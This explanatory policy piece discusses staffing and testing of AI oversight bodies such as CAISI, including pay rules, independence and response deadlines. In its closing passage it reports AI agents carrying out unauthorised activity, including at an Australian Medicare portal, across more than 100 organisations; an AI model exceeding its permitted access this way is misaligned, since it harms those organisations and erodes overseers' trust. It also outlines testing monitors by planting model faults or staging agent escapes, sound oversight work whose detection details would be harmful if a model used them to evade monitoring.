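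Congress solved this problem for the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002, when the commission was losing lawyers and accountants to better-paid jobs, by letting it set its own pay scale. Clayton later ran the commission, so he should know how its pay system works. The federal personnel office can also approve higher pay for a limited number of critical posts. Its director, Scott Kupor, helps lead the Force and could start doing this without a new law.

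Special pay rules can take years to have any effect. In 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security create a separate system for hiring and paying cybersecurity experts, but the department didn't launch it until November 2021. If an AI agency took that long, developers would release several generations of models before it could use such a system to hire anyone.

CAISI could fill some gaps by borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits, which federal law already allows. Hatheway would go further and fund a network of independent research institutes with their own computers. These institutes could set their own salaries and would be harder for a president to silence, but they would still need a law requiring developers to give them access.

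### What would show that either side was ready

The same test could measure the competence of a developer's monitoring team or an agency. An outside team would plant faults in a model, or stage an agent's escape, without warning the people on duty, and then count how many they caught and how quickly. It would need to run many trials, because a team that catches only 86 per cent of faults would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching 20 out of 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). To be similarly confident that a team misses fewer than 1 in 100, testers would need it to catch about 300 in a row.

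Independence is harder to test, because it shows only when acting on a finding would hurt the developer. A developer would pass if an evaluator who was free to publish the reasons advised it to hold back a finished model, and it did so even though rivals were already matching that model. Anthropic has to decide in January whether to begin training or wait longer. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A statement from its embedded evaluators that the security work was finished would be better evidence than the framework.

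CAISI would show its political independence if it published a finding that embarrassed a company the president liked and its director still had the job a year later. It would first need a permanent director and permission to publish, both of which the administration could provide without waiting for Congress.

To act in time, an agency would have to complete its tests within the 30 days the June order allows and get the developer to fix any serious fault before release. A developer would have to stop a dangerous agent within an hour, as OpenAI now intends, and warn any victims within a day or so. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but unless it publishes when it discovered each case, outsiders cannot tell whether it now gives warnings sooner.
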